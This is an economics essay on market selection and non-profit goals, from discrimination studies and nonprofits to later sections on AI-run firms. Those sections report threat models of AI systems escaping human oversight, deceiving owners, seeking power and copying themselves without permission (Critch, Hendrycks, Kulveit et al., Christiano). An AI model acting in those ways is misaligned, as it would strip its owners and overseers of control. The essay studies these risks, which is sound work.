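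Becker noticed one reason a takeover may fail. Suppose a baker employs only men and earns 2 a year, while a buyer who would hire women could earn 6. At an interest rate of 6 per cent, the bakery is worth 100 to that buyer. If the baker dislikes having women around, he should sell, because the 100 will bring him 6 a year and he will have no women to employ. But if he enjoys giving jobs to men, which Becker called nepotism, he loses that pleasure when he sells. He will keep the bakery if the pleasure is worth more than 4 a year to him. The same applies to any goal that an owner can pursue only by running the firm.

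Competition may also end the gap in pay without ending the prejudice. As unprejudiced bakers expand, they hire more women and bid up women's wages. Once a woman also costs 11, a prejudiced baker can keep employing only men without paying more than his competitors.

Competition does not drive out employers who discriminate to suit prejudiced customers or workers. If customers will pay more to be served by men, a baker does not lose profit by hiring men. In Becker's models, such prejudice affects wages and prices but leaves profit unrelated to whom a firm employs.

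Becker also reported that monopolies discriminated against black people more often than competitive businesses did. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023) recounts that Becker gave no reason for this, and that Alchian and Reuben Kessel asked in 1962 what the reason was. A baker without rivals also loses 4 by hiring four men, though he can bear the loss more easily. The loss is smaller if something prevents him from keeping the money he would save by hiring women. Suppose he would earn 12 by hiring women, but a regulator caps his profit at 8. He can earn 8 by hiring men, so his prejudice costs him nothing.

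### Banks, imports and women's pay

Limits on branching once sheltered American banks from competition, and such shelter lets employers indulge preferences other than profit. Until the 1970s, only twelve states let banks open branches freely within the state, and the others lifted their restrictions gradually over the next 25 years. *The Division of Spoils* (Black and Strahan, 2001) used these differences in timing to compare the pay of bank employees with that of other workers, in states that had deregulated and states that had not. This kept national trends from distorting the result. Bank wages had been rising across the country, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have suggested that deregulation raised them.

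Men's wages in banking fell by about 12 per cent after deregulation and women's by only 3 per cent. Black (1999), in *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination*, adds that the share of women in managerial jobs rose by about 4 percentage points. Banks sheltered from competition seem to have shared their extra profit with their employees, mostly with the men.

Black and Strahan's study of pay in banking is good evidence that competition limits what employers can spend on a preference, but it doesn't show that competition eliminated those employers. The study measured pay across the industry, where a bank that cut men's wages has much the same effect as one that closed. Women's pay did not rise in absolute terms, but it improved relative to men's because men's pay fell more.

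Black also describes a study of rising imports that she did with Elizabeth Brainerd. They compared industries in which the four largest firms made at least 40 per cent of sales with industries that were already competitive. In the concentrated industries, an extra 10 percentage points of import share reduced the gap between men's and women's pay by about 6.6 per cent relative to the competitive ones, after allowing for education, age and race. This effect accounts for roughly a quarter of the narrowing of the gap in manufacturing between 1977 and 1994. But Black reports that trade lowered women's relative pay overall, because imports also hurt it in other ways.

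### Factories that employ few women

Hellerstein and colleagues studied profits instead of wages. If women cost an employer less than their work is worth, factories with more women should earn more. The researchers matched American census records of workers to 3,089 factories and compared factories within the same narrow industry in 1989.

Among factories in the top quarter by share of their industry's output, those with 10 percentage points more women in their workforce had a profit rate about 1.6 percentage points higher. Among factories with small shares, the proportion of women made no clear difference to profit. This is what Becker's theory predicts if only firms with market power can afford to discriminate. Another possible explanation is that the profitable factories used some technology that suited them to employing women, although controlling for narrow industries makes this less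 likely.

Between 1990 and 1995, factories that employed few women did not grow significantly more slowly than others, and their owners were not significantly more likely to sell them. In the version of their study published in 2002, Hellerstein and colleagues again conclude that discrimination had not hurt employers in the market over the period.

The estimates are imprecise. Within the margin of error, a factory with 10 percentage points more women could have had sales growth about 4 points higher over the five years, or nearly 5 points lower. Hellerstein and colleagues also warn that five years may be too short to see the effect of competition. Still, these employers were giving up money every year and had kept both their factories and their market share.

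### Austrian start-ups

The penalty is easier to see among new firms, which are more fragile. In *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, Weber and Zulehner (2014) followed start-ups through Austrian social security records, which link every private-sector worker to an employer. The 2010 draft covers 29,935 firms that opened between 1978 and 2003 and had at least five workers at some point in their first year. It compares the share of women in each firm at the end of its first year with the industry average.

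The quarter of firms with the lowest share of women for their industry closed about 18 months earlier than firms in the middle, a large difference given that the median firm lasted about six years. Firms with an unusually high share of women lasted no longer than those in the middle. The pattern was stronger among larger firms, as expected if it reflects employers' choices, because in a firm of five workers the share of women depends heavily on who happened to apply.

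Weber and Zulehner had no direct measure of prejudice, and a firm might employ few women for other reasons. They therefore looked at firms that opened when few women were taking new jobs in the firm's region and industry, so even an unprejudiced employer would have hired more men. These firms also seemed more likely to close, although the estimates are less precise. If so, hiring expensive workers shortened a firm's life, whatever the employer's reason for hiring them.

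Among firms that lasted at least five years, those that started with the fewest women increased their share of women the most. Weber and Zulehner take this as a sign that employers learned. But some of the increase is probably arithmetic, since a firm that starts with no women cannot reduce its share.

This selection did not noticeably change the pay gap between men and women in Austria, which had been more or less stable for decades. In 2003–2005 the gap was about 22 per cent among full-time employees, or 12 per cent after allowing for differences such as education and occupation. In Weber and Zulehner's model, the gap persists because competition removes the worst of the prejudiced employers, but new ones keep arriving, unaware of what their prejudice will cost them. The earlier example of the town with 100 bakeries, where half of the newcomers ran their businesses badly, works the same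 way.

### Employers who turned away black applicants

In 2004 Pager and her colleagues measured discrimination directly by sending teams of young men to apply for jobs at 170 businesses in New York City. Each team had one white, one black and one Latino applicant, matched for age, appearance and manner, with fictitious résumés showing the same education and experience. White applicants received a callback or an offer 31 per cent of the time, Latino applicants 25 per cent and black applicants 15 per cent.

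She later traced 139 of the employers in a business database. Of those that had discriminated against the black applicant, 36 per cent had gone out of business by 2010, compared with 17 per cent of the others. The difference remained after she controlled for size, sales and industry. The period included the 2008 financial crisis, which presumably made wasteful practices harder to sustain.

Only 33 employers had discriminated, so the percentages come from about 12 closures among them and 18 among the other employers. Each employer had also seen only one team, and some may have turned the black applicant away for a temporary reason. Pager doesn't claim that discrimination caused the closures. Employers who hire on a "gut feeling" may also invest badly or neglect their accounts, and these habits could have put them out of business.

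Even if prejudice was the whole cause, the elimination was slow. About 21 of the 33 discriminating employers were still open after six years and a severe recession. Discriminators made up 24 per cent of the businesses at the start and, if none changed their behaviour, 19 per cent of the survivors. At that rate, the ratio of discriminators to other employers would halve about every sixteen years. If 24 per cent of the newcomers that replaced the closed businesses also discriminated, the discriminators' share would never fall below about 13 per cent.

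### Nonprofits that value output

The discriminating employer in Becker's model gains nothing in the market from his preference. Some other goals lead a firm to produce more and charge less than a profit-seeking firm would. Lakdawalla and Philipson (2006), in *The nonprofit sector and industry performance*, argue that such firms have a competitive advantage over those that seek only profit.

The bakeries from earlier sections show how this can happen. Successive batches cost 6, 8, 10 and 12, and an owner needs 6 beyond those costs to do as well as she could elsewhere. At a price of 10, a profit seeker who makes three batches has exactly 6 left. Suppose another baker cares about feeding the town, and each batch she bakes is worth 1 to her on top of what it sells for. At a price of 10 she also has 6 left from three batches, plus satisfaction worth 3. At a price of 9 she has only 3 left, but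 the satisfaction makes up the other 3, so she is willing to stay. The profit seeker can keep at most 4 at that price, by making two batches, so he leaves.

If there are enough bakers like her to supply the whole town, they will keep opening bakeries until the price falls to 9, which drives out the profit seekers. This can happen even if they are less efficient. Suppose each of her batches costs 0.5 more than his. At a price of 9.5, three batches bring in 28.5 and cost her 25.5, so she gets 3 in money and 3 in satisfaction, exactly the 6 she needs to stay. The profit seeker can keep at most 5, so he leaves.

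The result depends on how many such bakers there are. If they can supply only half the town, the price must stay at 10 to keep enough profit seekers in business, and both kinds of bakery survive. In *Nonprofit Production and Competition*, also by Lakdawalla and Philipson, the nonprofit share of an industry falls as public subsidies pay for more of the demand, and rises with the number of firms. The first prediction fits the example because demand beyond what the public-spirited bakers can serve brings in profit seekers.

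A nonprofit may also outgrow a more profitable rival that pays out part of its profit, like the weaker bakery in the earlier example of retained earnings. The nonprofit cannot pay profit out to owners, so it can reinvest all of it. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) remark that universities have retained their income for centuries.

### What pays for the goal

Nonprofits often receive tax relief and donations, so their survival does not show that their goal itself helps them. *Nonprofit Production and Competition* separates what a firm's managers want from the legal status they choose. The table applies this separation to a bakery that makes three batches, which cost 24. The last column shows how much the bakery can spend each year on some other purpose, such as free bread, and still stay open.

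| Source of support | Price | Left after costs | Needed to stay open | Available for the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Rivals pay a quarter of their profit in tax, and the bakery pays none | 10.67 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| No rivals nearby | 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Donors supplied the capital and want no return | 10 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| The owner accepts 3 instead of 6 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

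The owner's own goal keeps the bakery going only in the last row. In the second row, the price stays up because rivals need 8 before tax to keep 6. If the government ended the tax exemption, the bakery would have nothing left for free bread. The same would happen in the third row if a competitor arrived.

Glaeser and Shleifer offer an explanation that does not rely on tax relief. Customers sometimes cannot prove to a court that a seller cut corners. Suppose good flour costs a baker 1 more per batch and is worth 2 more to customers, who cannot tell which flour she used. They will expect a profit-seeking baker to use the cheap flour and will pay accordingly. A baker who may not pocket the saving has less reason to cheat, so customers may trust her and pay the extra 2. She then earns 1 more per batch because of the limit on her profit. Eggleston (2024), in *Nonprofits and the Scope of Government*,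 applies a similar argument to governments that buy services such as health care. A nonprofit whose mission matches the government's may be the better supplier, because it can credibly promise to keep to the spirit of a contract when something unforeseen happens.

### Hospitals

Nonprofit, for-profit and government hospitals in the United States work in the same markets, so they can be used to test whether competition drives out firms with other goals. *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?* compares markets where for-profit hospitals have larger and smaller shares. If competition from for-profit hospitals reduced the money nonprofits have for other aims, nonprofit margins should be lower where for-profit hospitals are more common. The study found no significant effect on nonprofit margins. Its results fit best with theories in which hospitals try to maximize their own output, which is close to what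 the bakery example assumes.

The finding does not explain why nonprofits compete successfully. Tax relief would also protect their margins, and for-profit hospitals may choose markets where everyone's margins are good. The study also found that the medical services that nonprofits provide vary with the mix of hospitals around them. A nonprofit can therefore survive alongside profit-seeking hospitals while changing what it does, so its survival does not prove that it has kept its original purpose.

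Competition can also act on hospitals through takeovers. The Cato Institute's *Control Without Ownership* reports that hospital systems acquired 4.8 per cent of for-profit hospitals each year, and that the rate for similar nonprofits was 2 percentage points lower. At those rates, half of the for-profits would change hands in about 14 years and half of the nonprofits in about 24. Poor finances made a takeover more likely for both, but the effect was smaller for nonprofits.

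Weaker takeover pressure leaves a nonprofit's managers freer to pursue its mission, but also freer to run it badly. Acquisitions were unrelated to the quality of a nonprofit hospital's service or the charitable care it gave, so the takeover market did not favor hospitals that used this freedom well.

### Foundations and cooperatives

A charitable foundation can own an ordinary company and spend the dividends on its purpose without handicapping the company. If the foundation takes 30 per cent of the profit for medical research, the company has as much left to invest as it would under an owner who took 30 per cent for personal spending. The charitable goal puts the company at a competitive disadvantage only if the foundation takes more than rival owners do, or makes the company give up profit, for example by keeping open a factory that loses money. A foundation with a controlling stake can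 also refuse every takeover bid, which protects the charitable purpose but also protects poor managers.

In a worker cooperative, the employees own the firm and care about their pay and jobs as well as the return on their capital. Suppose three people own a bakery that makes three batches at a total cost of 24, including a wage of 5 for each of them. At a price of 10 per batch, they earn 15 in wages and 6 in profit, or 7 each. If the price falls to 9, profit falls to 3. An ordinary owner who needs a profit of 6 will close, but the three members still earn 6 each and will probably carry on if other jobs are scarce.

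The goal of maximizing income per member can keep a cooperative small. Suppose a bakery has three members who each earn 7 a year, and a fourth worker would add 6 a year to what it earns before wages. An ordinary owner who pays a wage of 5 would gain 1 by hiring her. If the members have to share equally with her, each would get only 6.75, so they turn her away. Such a firm could last for decades while rivals that hire freely take a growing share of the market.

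## Selection arguments about AI systems and their owners

In the real cases, the nonprofit managers, prejudiced employers and cooperative members ran their firms themselves or hired people to run them. Researchers who study the dangers of AI have asked how competition would affect firms run by AI systems, and several have concluded that it would remove any purpose that serves people. Their arguments differ in whether competition selects among AI systems, ways of running a firm, or owners. For each argument to work, Winter's conditions must hold for the candidates in question, chiefly that they differ, that the differences last and that the better performers grow.

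### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch told a story about companies that outcompete everyone who tries to control them. He credited an earlier version to the blogger Scott Alexander, who in 2016 described an "ascended economy" of companies that trade with one another, operate without people and gradually come to disregard human values.

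In Critch's story, software firms sell an assistant that studies a company's cash flow and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let it direct their staff. Companies that don't do this fall behind, so nearly all companies automate. The automated companies in mining, construction and utilities then trade mainly with one another, until they need nothing from outside. For years they sell people cheap goods, so nobody can persuade a court that they do harm. By the time people realize that the companies are pursuing something other than human welfare, they can't stop them, and the companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

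The story depends on four links:

1. Companies that automate their decisions do better than companies that don't.
2. The rest automate too, or lose their place.
3. Automated companies need people less and less.
4. Their AI systems pursue production whether or not the owners want it.

Critch also told the story with engineers automating their jobs before managers do, and with banks and governments that try to adapt. Countries with strict rules then loosen them or lose business to countries with lax ones. He wanted to show that the outcome may not depend on who takes which step. He compared the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the others keep going and she catches up, so it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade her alone. He therefore proposed reducing competitive pressure and finding ways for companies to cooperate,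 as well as making individual AI systems safe.

The first two links apply the market-selection hypothesis to a method of management. The larger the advantage, the faster they would work. If an automated bakery earned 50 per cent a year and its rival 5, the rival's relative size would halve about every two years, compared with 38 years for the earlier bakeries that earned 10 and 8 per cent. So these links are plausible if the software is as good as Critch supposes. But once every company has automated, selection can no longer favour automated companies over others.

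The fourth link needs a separate argument, because a company can automate and still serve its owners. In the story, the AI systems get their objectives from training, which rewarded productive business practices in the early days of the software, so the unwanted goal is present before competition begins. For selection to spread it, companies that produce for the sake of producing would have to outgrow equally automated companies that produce for their owners' benefit.

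### Hendrycks on selection among AI systems

In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks applied the theory of natural selection to AI systems. He argued that the systems will vary because companies will adapt them to different tasks, and that companies will copy the ones that work best. He also argued that competition will push companies to give the systems more freedom, and that companies will stop checking a system's work after months or years without a mistake that needed correcting. Hendrycks concluded that the most influential systems would tend to be selfish, and might deceive people and seek power.

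He pointed out that natural selection doesn't require genes, and cited the Price equation, which describes how any trait changes in a population whose members leave copies. It can be written as

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × d) / W

where z measures the trait in each member, w is the number of copies that member leaves and W is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when members with more of the trait leave more copies. In the second term, d is the change in the trait between a member and its copies, and E means the average over all members.

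Suppose that a tenth of the AI managers in a trade break safety rules whenever they expect to get away with it, and the rest never do. Breaking rules saves money, so each rule-breaker leads to 1.2 copies the next year and each law-abiding manager to 1. Selection alone would raise the rule-breakers' share from 10 to about 11.8 per cent. If developers found and retrained 15 per cent of the rule-breakers' copies, the share would stay at 10 per cent. If they retrained more than one in six each year, rule-breaking would die out.

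The second term measures how well traits persist from one round to the next, which is Winter's condition of continuity. AI systems could meet that condition better than human firms do, because programs can be copied exactly, while a bakery's habits change with its staff. But developers can rewrite a program much more easily than an owner can change the habits of a hundred people. Hendrycks noted that AI systems might pass through an enormous number of generations in a human lifetime. That speeds up selection only if the copies keep the trait and the trait remains advantageous.

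Whether breaking the law is profitable depends on the fine and the chance of being caught. Hendrycks expected a system told "don't break the law" to lose to one told not to get caught, or to one told to risk breaking the law if the fine is less than the profit. Suppose breaking a rule saves a firm 100 and the fine is 1,000. If inspectors catch one offence in twenty, the rule-breaker gains 50 on average. If they catch one in five, it loses 100 on average, and selection favours the law-abiding system.

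Hendrycks's conclusion also depends on what he means by "selfish". He used the word for behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whatever its intentions. He wrote that an AI system that takes over a clerk's job often counts as selfish even though it intends nothing. By that definition, a system that does what its owner wants can be selfish, so selection for selfish AI systems doesn't imply selection for systems that disobey.

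Selection can make AI systems disobedient only if disobedient systems leave more copies than obedient ones. At present a program spreads mostly because people decide to run it, and a manager who notices that her AI system lies to her has a good reason to replace it. Disobedience can spread only if she doesn't notice, if the system brings in enough money that she puts up with it, or if it can copy itself without her permission. Hendrycks expected companies to check their systems less as the systems got better, which would make all three more likely. His argument therefore depends on the assumption that firms that check their AI systems carefully will lose to firms that don't.

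### Firms that replace people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that companies with strict human oversight would be at a significant disadvantage to those that hand over control, because AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions about investment and supplies. AI systems can also work without rest, and a company can copy them for the price of the computing, while people take years to train. Kulveit and colleagues think decision-makers who resist these pressures will eventually lose out to those who don't.

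The paper argues more broadly that the economy serves people because companies need their work and pay them for it, and people spend the money on things they want. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI systems do the work, companies will stop paying most people, and production will serve whoever still has money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making individual AI systems obey their designers would not be enough to prevent this.

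In this account, competition selects among ways of running a firm, and it can do so even if the AI systems are perfectly obedient. The account fits Winter's conditions fairly well, because firms differ in how many people they employ, they keep their methods for a while, and cheaper methods help them grow. But how much cheaper AI is depends partly on the law. Kulveit and colleagues note that employers must pay taxes and meet safety standards for human workers, with few equivalents for AI. Suppose a clerk costs a bakery 10 a year, of which 3 is tax, and an AI system costs 8. A bakery that keeps its clerk pays 2 more than one that uses AI, but without the tax it would pay 1 less.

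An owner might also accept a lower return to keep her staff, as some of the earlier bakers did for other reasons. She could lose this option if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, a development that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If a baker accepts a return of 4 a year and a data centre pushes up her rent by 1, she has only 3 left. If she owns her shop, she doesn't pay the higher rent, but by staying she gives up the higher rent she could charge someone else.

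The selection argument is stronger for workers than for owners. A baker who replaces her staff with AI systems still owns the bakery and can spend its profit on people. Kulveit and colleagues allow that people might stay prosperous through owning capital, government redistribution or a basic income. They call this relative disempowerment, because people's share in economic decisions would shrink even while they were rich. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities. If AI systems carry out their owners' wishes, which of these happens depends mainly on how many people own capital or have a claim on its income, and on what the owners want.

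Owners would also lose their influence if they handed decisions to systems that did not serve them, or if AI systems came to own property. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. An AI system that kept its own earnings would be another owner with its own goals, and competition could then favor either it or human owners.

### What is left to select when AI systems obey

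Suppose two bakers buy the same AI manager, which does whatever they say. One tells it to make as much money as possible and the other tells it to feed the town. Their bakeries will behave differently, but selection can act only on the differences between the owners and their instructions, because the AI systems are the same. Hendrycks's less responsible corporations, which give their systems weaker limits, are an example. If those corporations prosper, competition has favoured owners willing to break the law, as it could have when their managers were human.

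Whether an owner's goal handicaps her then depends on what it makes the firm do. The usual reply to selection arguments about AI is that the goal need not change what the firm does. Paul Christiano, an American researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems try to do what people want), set out this idea before Critch did. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), he supposes that AI systems with aims of their own control 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99. One might hope that people would end up with at least 99 per cent of what there is to gain.

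Paul Christiano's "The strategy-stealing assumption" takes its reasoning from Jessica Taylor. If people are divided into 99 groups, each with 1 per cent of the resources and each as good at gaining influence as the AI systems, there are 100 contestants in identical positions. By symmetry each can expect the same share, so the 99 groups together expect 99 per cent. The name comes from a proof about certain board games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any move and then use the same method. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no sure way to win.

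An owner whose goal is not profit can tell her AI manager to run her bakery exactly as a profit maximizer would, and spend the money on her goal later. Suppose two bakeries start with 100 and earn 10 per cent a year. One owner wants to be rich and the other wants to give away bread. If both reinvest everything, each has about 1,745 after thirty years, and the second owner can then give away far more bread than she could have at the start.

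This reply holds even if the market-selection hypothesis is entirely true, since the two bakeries behave identically for thirty years. Human managers could be told to do this too, but an owner may struggle to find one who is both very good at making money and willing to hand it all over. An obedient AI system would remove that difficulty.

Selection could even favour the generous owner, because someone saving for a purpose decades away may be more patient than a rival who wants to enjoy his money, and patience raises the survival index. But the reply works much less well for a goal that must be pursued immediately. If the town is hungry now, and a baker spends a fifth of her return on bread every year, her wealth grows at 8 per cent instead of 10, and she has about 1,006 after thirty years. The same problem applies to goals about how a firm operates, such as keeping its staff, because the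 owner has to pursue them while she competes.

### How the strategy-stealing assumption can fail

In a 2021 discussion of Critch's story, Christiano listed several advantages that a firm without human purposes might have. The first was that it may be easier to build a corporation that maximizes its output of some product than one that its shareholders really control. An owner cannot copy a rival's strategy of running a powerful AI system if she cannot make such a system work for her.

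His second candidate was saving. People save about a quarter of the world's income, while firms that seek only power might save nearly all of theirs, and governments might cut taxes to attract them. Christiano thought differences in saving would shift shares of the world very slowly. If everyone else saves 99 per cent and he saves 95, he wrote, his share will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

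The earlier formula for growth through retained earnings gives an even smaller loss. If the rest of the economy has grown by a factor G while reinvesting a share b₂ of its return, an owner who reinvests b₁ at the same return has a fraction of her original share equal to about

G^(b₁/b₂ − 1)

With G = 10,000, b₁ = 0.95 and b₂ = 0.99, that is about 0.69, so he would lose 31 per cent, not half. By the same formula, owners who didn't change their habits would lose far more. If they reinvested only a quarter of their return and their rivals reinvested all of it, they would be left with a thousandth of their original share. Christiano's argument therefore requires that owners want to keep their influence and are willing to save for it, or that a government taxes their rivals. He remarked that taxes usually transfer far more from high savers to low savers than these differences amount to.

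The third candidate was that keeping the Earth fit for people could become very expensive compared with the size of the economy, but he found no version of this plausible. He took more seriously the danger that owners would lose their savings before they could use them as planned, either in a scramble for resources in space with insecure property rights or in a war between groups that save at different rates.

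A commenter on the 2019 post argued that a safe AI system may have to respect its user's present wishes and correct its behaviour when she objects, but that some successful strategies are too subtle for her to understand. She must then either reject those strategies, and be unable to match a rival whose AI system doesn't need anyone's approval, or approve them blindly and no longer know whether the system serves her.

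### The exchange between Critch and Christiano

Commenting on Critch's post, Christiano objected that the companies in the story were not serving their owners at all. He argued that an automated company that served its shareholders would also produce efficiently and join the network of trades, and asked when it would start to use its resources against the shareholders' interests. Competition rewards companies that produce, he argued, but does not require them to value production for its own sake.

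Critch answered with a story about a company's board and its automated chief executive. At first they meet regularly so that the board can correct the system's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, and its competitors have stopped holding them, so the board tells the system to act alone. The system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. The boards are in the same position as the two owners in Fershtman and Judd's model who both reward sales.

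Christiano replied that a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. If the board has to check every day to get its property back, the system was never trying to serve it. On this view, competition explains why boards would give such a system so much freedom, but the danger comes from the system.

The disagreement was partly about whether alignment is all or nothing. Critch treated it as a matter of degree and warned against rounding 0.9999 up to 1, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near 1. The same figure shows what the board could lose by cancelling its meetings. If each decision keeps 99.99 per cent of the system's fit with the board's wishes and nothing restores the rest, half the fit is gone after about 6,900 decisions. If the board corrects the system fully after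 every 1,000 decisions, the fit never falls below about 90 per cent. Another participant suggested that the dispute depended on how hard such corrections are. If a small team can make one in a few days, Critch's system is only slightly misaligned to begin with. If each one takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better.

Critch also defended the stronger claim that entities that plan only to acquire more resources tend to beat entities that care about, for example, people's relationships with their children. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group that cares only about efficiency develops in one culture, and the other culture copies it to keep up. The two groups then cooperate with each other more easily than the cultures do, because their goals are simpler.

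Selection doesn't explain why companies would give up profit to raise total production, a step that the original story also left unexplained. Christiano pointed out that an American manufacturer that freely shared its best methods with Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them. Competition would remove companies that gave up profit for total production or any other goal. Critch replied that automated companies might bargain with one another more quickly and creatively, which could make cooperation profitable. That may be so, but the same skill would also help companies that serve their owners, unless serving them makes a company slower.

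Carl Shulman, another participant, argued that governments would step in, because the leading powers regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction and are few enough to bargain with each other. Honest AI advisers would warn them of the danger in time. He conceded that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers. Critch put at least a 10 per cent chance on a race this century in which two or more cultures give up control of their technology until humanity dies out. Shulman thought most of that risk would be eliminated if AI systems reliably served their own users.

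Christiano seems right that competition does not by itself turn an obedient system into a disobedient one. Critch's example of the board shows the narrower point that owners may knowingly accept less control than they want because their rivals have done so. How much control they would give up depends on the cost of oversight, for which neither Christiano nor Critch had figures.

### Whether customers decide

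Matthew Barnett has argued that customers' wishes shape what competing AI companies offer, which reverses Hendrycks's argument. Customers can move to a competitor if a company's systems cheat or ignore them, so selection should favour systems that do what customers want. The systems that spread would usually be ones people like to use.

This version meets Winter's conditions as well as Hendrycks's does and is more specific about who does the choosing. It has the same weakness as the flour example, in which buyers could not tell good flour from bad. Competition rewards the system that seems to serve customers best, and a system that hides its mistakes may seem better than an honest one. Christiano similarly told Critch that, for many uses, people would be reasonably happy with systems that look good to the board and pass the audits, so commercial incentives may not be enough to make such systems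 safe.

Customers' wishes also do not reflect the interests of everyone else. Suppose one AI manager saves a bakery 5 a year, and another saves it 6 by dumping waste that costs the neighbours 3. Bakers who care only about their own bills will buy the second. A participant in the 2021 discussion noted that owners can be harmed in the same way. A shareholder may lose more than she gains if her company raises its share price by poisoning the place where she lives.

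Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that customers will keep their influence, which is that most of them get their money from work. Suppose people buy 70 of every 100 units of output today and AI systems take over their jobs. If their income from savings and government payments covers only 20 units, sellers who follow demand will supply them with only 20. The 50 units they no longer buy will go to whoever receives the income they lost. If that is a small group of owners with obedient AI systems, the economy will still follow human wishes, but those of far fewer people.

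## What a non-financial goal costs a principal who directs AI

A principal is the person or organization on whose behalf an AI system acts. A principal whose goal makes their capital grow more slowly than their rivals' will lose market share, even if the system is highly capable and does what they ask. The difference in growth depends on the kind of goal and on who else helps to pay for it.

### Where the cost falls

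The results of the economists discussed so far suggest dividing goals by where their cost falls, into spending goals, operating goals and product goals, though none of these economists divides them this way.

A spending goal concerns what an owner does with profit once the firm has earned it, such as a baker's wish to pay for a hospital. Like a charitable foundation that owns a company, the baker falls behind her rivals only if she takes more money out of her firm than they take out of theirs. She can also put off the spending, as the strategy-stealing assumption supposes.

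An operating goal concerns how the firm works. The baker might tell her AI manager never to dismiss anyone, never to mislead a supplier, or to get her approval before it signs a contract. Such rules can lower her return every year, and she can't put them off the way she can put off the hospital.

A product goal is one that the output itself serves, such as feeding the town. Pursuing it costs a baker money if she bakes more than the most profitable amount, unless a rival expects this and cuts back, as in the town with two bakeries. An AI manager could make her commitment easier to believe because she can publish its instructions, though her rival can't be sure she hasn't changed them since.

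The same goal can be of more than one kind. Insisting on good flour is an operating goal if customers can't tell the difference, and a product goal if they can and will pay for it. An AI company's promise to limit its investors' returns is a spending goal, while a promise to stop training models until they are safe is an operating goal.

### How much a rule can cost

The survival index, which multiplies an owner's patience by her return, can be used to quantify these costs. Suppose an ordinary owner earns 10 per cent a year and spends 3 per cent of her wealth, so her wealth is multiplied each year by 1.10 × 0.97, or 1.067. A second owner's AI system follows a rule that lowers her return by one percentage point, but she spends only 1 per cent of her wealth. Her wealth is multiplied by 1.09 × 0.99, or 1.079, so she gains share despite the rule. If the rule lowers her return by five points,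 the factor is 1.040, and her wealth halves relative to the ordinary owner's about every 26.5 years.

The most that the second owner's rule can cost without her losing share is

k = (1 + r)(c₂ − c₁) / (1 − c₁)

where r is the return without the rule, c₁ is the share of wealth she spends and c₂ is the share her rival spends. Here k is about 2.2 points. The table shows what happens on either side of that limit if the two owners start with equal wealth.

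| Points of return the rule costs | Her yearly growth factor | Her share of their wealth after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.089 | 74% |
| 1 | 1.079 | 64% |
| 2 | 1.069 | 53% |
| 3 | 1.059 | 41% |
| 5 | 1.040 | 21% |

A principal who withdraws less of her wealth than her rival can use the difference for both spending goals and operating goals. If she withdraws 1 per cent a year and gives another 2 per cent to a hospital, she takes out 3 per cent, the same as her rival, and any operating rule that costs money will then make her lose some share.

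The allowance exists only because her rival spends more than she does. Against a firm that reinvests everything and grows by a factor of 1.10, even the rule that costs one point halves her relative wealth about every 36 years. Both losses are slow, so an owner who cares about the next twenty years may reasonably accept a decline that would matter a great deal to a foundation planning for two centuries.

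An AI system might also raise a principal's return by investing well. Blume and Easley describe a 1992 result in which a single trader who bets according to the true probabilities, and saves at least as large a share of wealth as anyone else, eventually owns everything, whatever the trader wants the money for. A principal with a distant goal could tell her AI system to follow this strategy, but she would gain on her rivals only if it judged the probabilities better than their systems did or if she saved more.

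### What protects a principal

Outside money is the simplest protection. The owner whose rule costs five points earns 5 per cent and needs about 7.8 per cent to keep pace with her rival. A donor could close the gap by adding 2.8 per cent of the owner's capital each year. If the owner starts with 100, the gift is 2.8 in the first year, but it has to grow as fast as the business and would be about 19 a year after thirty years.

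Market power also protects a principal who pursues a non-financial goal. If investors require a 10 per cent return and her monopoly could earn 15, she can give up five percentage points before any investor has a reason to leave. This protection lasts longest where very high start-up costs keep competitors out.

Buyers who share the goal may pay for it. If a rule costs a grocer 1 per cent of her sales, she can recover the cost by charging all her customers 1 per cent more. If only a fifth of them care, those customers would have to pay 5 per cent more, and she would need some way to charge them separately. They would also want to know that she follows the rule. She could publish a record of everything her AI manager does, but few shoppers would read it.

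Investors can share the goal too. Suppose a firm has capital of 100 and its rule reduces its return from 10 per cent to 7. If half the capital comes from investors who insist on 10 per cent, they take 5 of the 7 it earns. The other investors get the remaining 2, a return of 4 per cent, and the firm can keep its capital as long as they accept that.

A rule that binds every competitor removes most of the handicap. If the law makes all grocers bear the extra 1 per cent, the price of groceries will tend to rise and no grocer will fall behind the others. This works only where inspectors can catch those who cheat. Suppose complying with the rule lowers a firm's annual return by five percentage points and prices don't rise. If one firm complies, another evades the rule, and both owners spend the same share of their wealth, the evader will double in size relative to the other about every fifteen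 years.

### What exposes one

The same rule takes a far larger share of a firm's profit when margins are thin. Suppose a grocer and a maker of ovens each have capital of 100 and earn 10 a year. The grocer has sales of 500 and keeps 2 per cent of them as profit, while the oven maker has sales of 50 and keeps 20 per cent. If both adopt a rule that costs 1 per cent of sales, the grocer's return on capital falls from 10 per cent to 5, and she will shrink relative to her rivals within a generation. The oven maker's return falls only to 9.5 per cent, and she could make up the difference by spending slightly less on herself.

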